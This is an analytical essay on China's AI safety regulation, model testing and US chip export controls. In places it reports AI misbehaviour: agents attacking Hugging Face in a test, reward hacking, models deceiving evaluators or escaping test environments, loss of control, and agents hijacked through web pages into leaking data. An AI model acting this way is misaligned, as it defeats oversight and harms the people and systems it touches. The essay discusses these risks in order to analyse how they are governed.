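Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of the model's hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. A safety framework should produce this sort of decision, though Z.ai had not published one. The company also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

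In October, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News' *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The team is to audit models during development, automate security tests and prepare for future risks. Seed said it would give the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called the team the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

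If The Paper is right, the most prominent Chinese companies had built frontier models for years without a department dedicated to catastrophic risk. Ten researchers is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, and the promise of computing power came as part of a recruitment campaign. A published test of a dangerous ability, or a release that the team delayed, would be useful evidence of change.

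Concordia AI, which publishes the annual survey *State of AI Safety in China*, reported in October on DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developer wanted. These methods are relevant to loss of control because an agent that cheats during training may also cheat after release.

### How a public AI service gets approval

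Chinese companies have less freedom towards the state than their missing frameworks might suggest. The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, administers them. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao describes how they apply:

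1. The rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China.
2. Before launch, the company may have to carry out a security assessment and register the service with the authorities.
3. Regulators may inspect the training data, the way workers labelled it, and the algorithms.
4. After launch, the company must control harmful content, protect its users and label material that AI has generated.

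In 2023 Chinese companies held back AI models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The first approvals were in effect licences, but the process now resembles registration. Companies still have to run a set of tests and submit the results, which takes many hours of staff time. Sheehan says most of this work concerns political and social content, because the government wants its censorship to cover AI as well.

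A company can therefore pass a demanding review without anyone checking whether its model helps with a biological weapon. The tests may also make models less safe for foreign users. CAISI found more Communist Party talking points in a later version of DeepSeek's R1 than in the first. Nobody has shown that the approval process caused this, but a company that must satisfy censors has a reason to train its model to repeat them.

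Because the rules cover services for the public, they also do little about a model that a company uses only internally or is still testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory could happen before the company had anything to register. The inspection of training data might reveal some problems earlier, but it is not continuous supervision.

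Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with continuing access to models in training. Zhao points out that Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a role. Amodei's plan is not American law either, so both countries share this weakness.

### Official guidance on catastrophic risk

The government's most detailed writing on catastrophic risk is in a series of guidance documents from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 works under the CAC's direction and has published a new AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

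*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses Framework 2.0, which covers almost 30 risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

| Risk in Framework 2.0 | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles | Leave sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data |
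| Criminals turn open models into malicious ones, or flaws spread from an open model to its copies | Do more to assess how flaws spread |
| People lose control of an advanced system | Keep final decisions with humans, and build in emergency stops for extreme situations |

The first countermeasure suits China's open models well because it is hard to undo after a model is released, but the second is weak. Sheehan and Singer call the measures for open models unsatisfying, though they think it significant that a body so close to the government acknowledged the risk at all.

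TC260's Framework 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. Officials would consider how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and that people should watch whether this outruns human foresight and control. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. Zhao says TC260 also mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and that it asks developers to check safety during training.

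The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and the framework covers both. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the third version lists threats to the state's ideology alongside catastrophic risks. In that version, TC260 also counts a loss of supplies due to other countries' export controls, such as American chip controls, as a safety risk of AI. Chinese and American officials can therefore agree that AI safety is important while meaning partly different things.

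None of the three versions is binding. Another commentary, OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, claims that the third still has practical force, because the CAC uses its categories when reviewing services for registration and is stricter with agents that can use tools. If so, companies would have a strong reason to follow the guidance. But the article also says the third version was the first to include principles for trustworthy AI, which Sheehan and Singer had already found in the second, so its claim about the CAC needs confirmation from a better source.

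### From guidance to binding standards

Guidance in China often leads to technical standards, which can become compulsory. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with the voluntary risk management framework that the US agency NIST published in January 2023, and expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. Recent events give this forecast some support. TC260 published a draft plan for standards in January 2025, four months after the first framework. By October, standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after it released Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

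The first standards, however, dealt with content. Work on other dangers became better organised in March 2026, when TC260 created a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, Concordia AI reports, Zhou called for advance preparation for frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published in April included agents, safety guardrails and data security, but not weapons. In May more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

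China seems closest to a binding rule against loss of control in its regulation of AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. It calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

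One reason for this attention was OpenClaw, an agent program that became very popular in China in early 2026. Security agencies warned that attackers could hijack it through web pages and make it leak data. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up work on agent standards considerably. It also suggests that Chinese regulators respond fastest to problems that ordinary users already have.

Lawmakers have been slower. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law creates no binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law after the rules on generative AI, and kept its influence through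 TC260's annual frameworks.

### Which rules bind

| Instrument | Main subject | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Content, training data and user protection | Yes, for services to the public in mainland China |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Telling people what AI has produced | Yes |
| Rules on companion AI (2026) | Protection of users, especially children | Yes |
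| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | General support for AI development and safety | Adds no new duties |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Content, agents, weapons and loss of control | No |
| Policy on AI agents (2026) | Security of agents, including loss of control | Unclear |
| National standard on agent safety | Agents | Would bind, but still in drafting |
| Industry alliance commitments | Frontier risks and general safety practice | No |

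Chinese officials can write specific, binding rules for AI when they choose to, as they did for companion AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that companies may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. No equally precise binding rule forbids companies from releasing a model that helps with chemical weapons. General criminal law might apply to some such cases, but it doesn't give developers a test to run or a threshold to observe.

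The policy on agents is hard to classify because Reuters describes rules that require developers to act, while Mint describes what appears to be the same document as guidelines. The policy's demands are so general that a company could claim to meet them with very little work.

### Who tests Chinese models

CAICT runs the best-known Chinese programme of safety tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT's 2025 evaluation of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated nine of them as medium risk and two as high risk. In one part of the test, people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards.

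These results support the second premise, and they come from an institution that gains nothing by making Chinese companies look bad. They don't show how American models would have done, because CAICT tested none. CAICT also withholds most of the models' names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. For example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack, but it did not name the model. Without the name, customers can't avoid the model, and its developer faces no embarrassment.

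In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. According to Concordia AI, the test categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this pattern if developers had trained mainly for content rules.

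In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future, though the harm would be very severe. It recommended long-term monitoring. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

China's counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, at least in name, is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of institutions launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a network of existing bodies whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It did not appear to be set up to test models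 itself. In the autumn of 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

Two of its members, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, so China has people with the skills to do this. But China has no public body that tests each important release and publishes the results under the model's name, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Foreign governments have therefore learned more about the dangers of some Chinese models from American tests than from Chinese ones.

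### Can the state impose safety quickly?

Some observers think China is better prepared than the United States for a sudden increase in danger from AI. Sheehan argues that Chinese regulators already have the offices, tests and procedures they need, which they built to control content. If the leadership decided that AI-enabled cyberattacks were an equally serious threat, the CAC could add a hacking test to a process that companies already follow. He contrasts this with the confused American response to Anthropic's Mythos model between April and July 2026.

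The delays of 2023 show that Chinese regulators can hold back a whole industry for months. OhmyNews argues more broadly that Chinese companies accelerate but the state can slow them without their consent, while US companies discuss slowing down and each decides for itself. This overstates the difference, because Washington can also act without a company's agreement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended within days of its release.

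The opposing view is that state control makes companies passive. The Future of Life Institute called a strategy of leaving the safety of highly advanced AI to government guidance "complete passivity". A company that waits for instructions will test for what regulators ask about, which so far has mostly been content.

Regulators depend on companies for information about new dangers. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who has advised on Chinese AI policy, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Both sides could miss a new danger if companies act only on orders from officials who are themselves waiting for reports. An American company with a detailed safety framework may break its promises, but its staff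 will at least have looked for dangerous abilities before release.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes China's current system of AI regulation as fragmented, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. He wants a law that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or use of AI that poses extreme risks. According to Concordia AI, he sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers on the need for a general AI law.

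The two views are compatible. The state can act quickly on a danger that its leaders take seriously, and companies will probably comply. Remler reports that Tencent and ByteDance restored their models' refusals after bad benchmark results, which shows that Chinese developers can fix a problem once somebody measures it. How safe Chinese models become therefore depends heavily on what the government chooses to measure.

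The Chinese government is paying more attention to catastrophic risk from AI. In May 2026 Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that AI safety had risen on the government's agenda but that officials had not yet made up their minds about it. In July President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that his words don't show whether he worries about the same dangers as AI safety researchers. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for special vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

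Beijing still puts economic growth first. It has pushed since early 2026 to bring AI into every industry, and it has not joined Western calls to slow down. Some developers are also sceptical. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that safety debates may concern only lower-level problems as long as no model has reached general intelligence, according to OhmyNews. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

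China may have little time to turn guidance into rules. ChinaTalk reports that a co-founder of Z.ai predicted China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of 2026, and that the American think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027. China's mandatory standard for agents was still being drafted in September. Trivium suggests that a major security incident could lead Beijing to restrict open releases, but that Beijing would then be more likely to close itself off than to share what had happened.

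## Chip export controls and access to computing power

The third premise is that Chinese progress depends partly on American inputs, and the fourth is that the United States can cut those inputs off. The evidence of dependence is strong for hardware. 80,000 Hours expected in late 2026 that American chips would provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The supply has been harder to cut off. For years Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and the American rule against large rentals took effect only on 19 November 2026.

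### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by their *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying operations per second by the bit length largely cancels the speed advantage. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both equal 15,832.

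CSET, the research group that analysed Chinese military procurement, has checked more than 900 chips against three criteria in the rules: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density criterion, a buyer could get around a limit on TPP by combining many small, efficient chips that each fall below it.

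Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship some chips in this tier after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2026, BIS added a TPP limit of 21,000 and now considers licences for China case by case for chips below it.

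| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Compared with 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half | Below |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | Below |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | Below |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | Above |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its total processing performance (TPP) is only 32 points below the start of the rule's lower tier. Its performance density is about 2.9, and at 3.2 the rule would have covered the chip even with that TPP.

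TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip must keep reading the model's parameters. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads about 4,800 gigabytes per second instead of 3,350. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor chip for training, but it reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second and is good for answering users' questions.

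### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. The H800 had the same processing performance as the H100, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for several months in 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. It replaced the connection speed test with one based on performance density and extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. It also stopped Chinese companies from ordering the chips through their foreign offices. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the controls are meant to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance, including the use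 of AI to design weapons of mass destruction. So the official case rested mainly on rivalry with China, and the argument about weak safeguards was an addition to it.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

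American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. In April the administration had told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, but it reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

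The H200 was a much larger concession, since it has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and it may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States.

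These conditions protect the American lead and American supply but allow large sales. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell up to 100,000 in China. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia.

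### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The main remaining gap was renting. A Chinese developer could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on chips that never entered China. The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits.

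National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sets out the central provision. Exporters need a licence if they know that a chip is going to a data centre where companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo can use, or will be able to use, chips with a combined TPP above 12 million. That is the combined processing performance of 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s. The main features of the rule are these:

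- It applies to data centres in any foreign country, and treats sites that share work over a network as one data centre.
- It covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is in a restricted country.
- Chip sellers must obtain information about a data centre's customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.
- BIS decides on applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

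Customers that train or provide models for a Chinese company also count towards the limit, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change of use can require a new licence, so a data centre can't avoid the rule by changing its customers after the chips are exported. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, they face restrictions on future supplies.

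The threshold still allows some training. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million H800 hours. The same work would take about five months on 757 H800s, just below the threshold. The largest Chinese training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would take about two years on 757 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. A developer could rent 700 chips at each of several large, unconnected sites to serve users or run small experiments, but a single large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly.

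The rule has two other gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because BIS regulates exports and a chip installed there has never left the country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems, and the exception will be hard to police if the same chips can also train a language model. Staying below the threshold does not always avoid the need for a licence, because BIS also interprets a 2023 control as covering data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, as National Law Review explains. BIS uses a 50% test to decide whether a company is the main user.

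The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS claims that its October 2023 rule already forbade some of these rentals, but it had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. An opponent could argue that BIS would not have sought that power if it already had it. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government, since the press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

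### How American chips still reach Chinese developers

The quality of published estimates varies greatly by route. Companies report legal sales, but smugglers do not, and data centres rarely name their customers.

Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the three months to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments. The United States approved sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, but 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026. These cards are normally used for games and design, and they perform just below the export limits. If every card had a TPP of 4,800, a million of them would have the raw processing performance of about 300,000 H100s, but they would be much less useful for training large models because they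 have less memory and slower connections.

Stockpiles are harder to count. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls, which gave DeepSeek a start that few other new companies had. BIS was worried about such purchases in 2022, and it later defended starting the controls immediately by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and chipmaking machines. But old chips become less useful as new ones improve, and an A100 has only about a seventh of the processing performance of a B200.

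CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because investigators see only the smuggling attempts that fail. In one case, a network that replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or about 4% of CNAS's central estimate.

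Pressure on transit countries can reduce the flow of chips to China. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government made exporters of such chips apply for a permit. According to 80,000 Hours, China's server imports from Malaysia and neighbouring Singapore later dropped by roughly four-fifths, though some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier reports the shipments.

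80,000 Hours finds that Chinese developers have obtained more computing power by renting it, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, than by buying chips legally or smuggling them. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. That was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and named ByteDance as a leading customer of Oracle and Google. By 2026 ByteDance was running a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent had a deal to rent chips from Oracle.

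In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the cluster's computing power was more than three times the November threshold that now applies.

### Chinese-made chips

China can produce AI chips, but it is short of the machines and memory needed to make good ones in large numbers. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older machines, which can make decent chips but not the best ones.

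Memory is a second bottleneck for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. The stockpiles will eventually run out, so unless Chinese memory production grows quickly, Huawei's output could stall even if its factories make more processors.

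Estimates of Huawei's output vary. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and Huawei's plan may prove too optimistic.

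Computing power also depends on the quality of the chips, not just their number. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. By the American formula, that is a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022. With 4-bit numbers, which developers often use to run finished models, Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 18 to 25 times as fast as the 950DT. Huawei can connect many weaker chips to make a powerful system, but this takes more electricity, memory and factory capacity.

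Chinese companies can also design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. The November rule makes this harder by giving factories fewer ways to show that such a chip falls outside the controls. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export law, because Huawei may have made them with American technology without a licence.

### The ratio of American to Chinese compute

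In 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that the United States had 16 times as much total compute as China. This advantage is smaller than the one it estimated for production, about 50 to 1, because American chips provide much of the compute China uses. The two estimates are roughly consistent. If Chinese chips supply one-third of China's total, the United States has about 48 times as much compute as China gets from its own chips. This is only a rough check, since production in one year differs from the total in use, and both estimates may be based on the same data.

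Other methods give a smaller gap. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters it tracked and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Epoch AI knew of only a fraction of the world's clusters and sorted them by location, so a cluster that ByteDance rented in Malaysia counted as Malaysian. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 estimates therefore doesn't show that the American advantage tripled in a year.

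Controls can widen the gap even when they don't reduce Nvidia's sales. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its cloud customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. While such shortages last, another buyer, often an American one, will take the chips Nvidia can't sell to China.

### Evidence that the controls bind

Export controls appear to have forced Chinese developers to change what they do. Developers have paid smugglers, bought a million graphics cards and carried hard drives to Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough good chips at home. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tencent and Alibaba executives told investors in late 2026 that Chinese laboratories would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

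Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or to excuse a disappointing model, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia had unused capacity after the rules tightened. The reports suggest that Chinese developers had been important customers and could not easily replace the computing power they lost. But the reports come from the first weeks after the change, when data centres may have turned away even customers they could lawfully serve.

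The AFP report in The Straits Times describes Chinese developers as worried. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, thinks the chip restrictions and American measures against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, says businesses that build products on existing models have hardly noticed the restrictions, because few of them train their own.

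The size of the capability lag also fits the view that chips matter. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect Chinese models to trail by about 13 months based on computing power alone. 80,000 Hours puts the measured lag at about six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation. Better engineering could also explain part of the difference, and the 13-month estimate is uncertain. Still, the comparison shows that having less computing power does not reduce capability proportionally.

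### What DeepSeek showed

The release of R1 in January 2025 convinced many people that the controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained the model for about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. A ban on chips seemed pointless if a Chinese company could match American models with so little computing power. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

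The $6 million covered only the final training process of V3, which is less than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the purchase of the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The training was efficient, but the total cost of developing the model was much higher.

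DeepSeek also used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that the first American rule had allowed. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do without American hardware. It better illustrates the delay between a rule and its effects, because chips that arrive before a ban can train models for years afterwards.

Chinese developers continued to release strong models in 2026, including Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. These releases are good evidence that the controls in force until then did not stop Chinese developers from following the American frontier closely. They can't show whether the new limit on renting works, because Moonshot released both models before the limit took effect.

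### Why better efficiency does not refute the controls

What a developer can achieve depends on how many operations its chips perform and how efficiently it uses those operations. Suppose American developers have 16 units of compute and Chinese developers have one. A new Chinese training method then makes each unit four times as productive. Chinese developers can now do with one unit what used to take four, and the American advantage falls from 16-fold to fourfold. Once American developers adopt the method, their 16 units can do what used to take 64, and their advantage returns to 16-fold.

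DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could copy them. A method helps close the gap for longer if its inventor keeps it secret. China's draft export rules could slow this copying, since they would require a licence to export the training methods of the country's largest models. Compute also has diminishing returns, so 16 times as much does not make a model 16 times as capable.

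Efficiency is a greater problem for the controls if danger depends on an absolute level of ability. Suppose a model needs the equivalent of eight old units to run a serious cyberattack without help. In the example, Chinese developers have the equivalent of four and will reach eight with one more doubling in efficiency. The American lead may be as large as ever by then, but the dangerous model will exist. Chip controls can delay that moment, but each more efficient method shortens the delay.

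Evidence against the controls would have to show that extra chips would not help Chinese developers much, or that the controls do not reduce their supply. If Chinese laboratories left lawful and affordable compute unused, a shortage of chips would probably not be what holds them back. A stronger test will come in late 2027. If the United States has enforced the limit on renting compute and distillation has also declined, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind American ones. If they have not, either compute matters less than advocates of the controls think or Chinese developers have found other supplies. Researchers would also have to account for any unrelated slowdown at American companies, which would narrow the gap even if the controls worked.

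A Chinese developer could provide direct evidence that efficiency gains weaken the controls by matching a current American model with far less compute, disclosing how much it used, and letting outsiders check the figure. Even then, American developers might be able to use the same method to move ahead again. Growth in Chinese chip production would also weaken the controls by replacing the chips they block.

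### The dispute over selling more chips

The US government wants to sell American technology abroad while keeping the most sensitive chips away from China. Its policies on H200s and rented chips balance these aims differently. In January 2026 BIS justified case-by-case licences for H200s by saying they were compatible with American technological superiority, while in November the Commerce Department treated access to fewer than 1,000 similar chips as requiring a licence.

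Jensen Huang argues that the controls have lost Nvidia its Chinese market, and that selling more chips to China would keep Chinese developers using American technology. Nvidia would profit from this policy, but the argument has some basis. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, to Huawei's alternative, CANN, and is reportedly training its next leading models on Huawei chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Washington can achieve less by withholding American chips as more Chinese software runs on Chinese ones.

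Supporters of controls answer that selling more chips to China would help its developers most while Chinese-made chips are still scarce. Remler and 80,000 Hours both support controls, and 80,000 Hours also hopes that a secure American lead would make it easier to slow AI development. The production figures support their view that China cannot yet replace American chips, but don't show that an American lead makes AI safer.

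Opponents have warned since the first rule that buyers would turn to other suppliers. During the comment period on the October 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American exports. According to 80,000 Hours' estimates, Chinese chips were still far from replacing American ones in 2026. Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can withhold the most important inputs, but their doubt applies better to training methods than to chips.

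Both sides could be right over different periods. Zhang Yi, the founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects the restrictions to put acute pressure on Chinese model training in the short term but also to speed up the adoption of domestic chips. He predicts that the change will become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software work well together. The timing depends more on how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese factories can make than on how many developers want to switch.

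## Training on the outputs of American models

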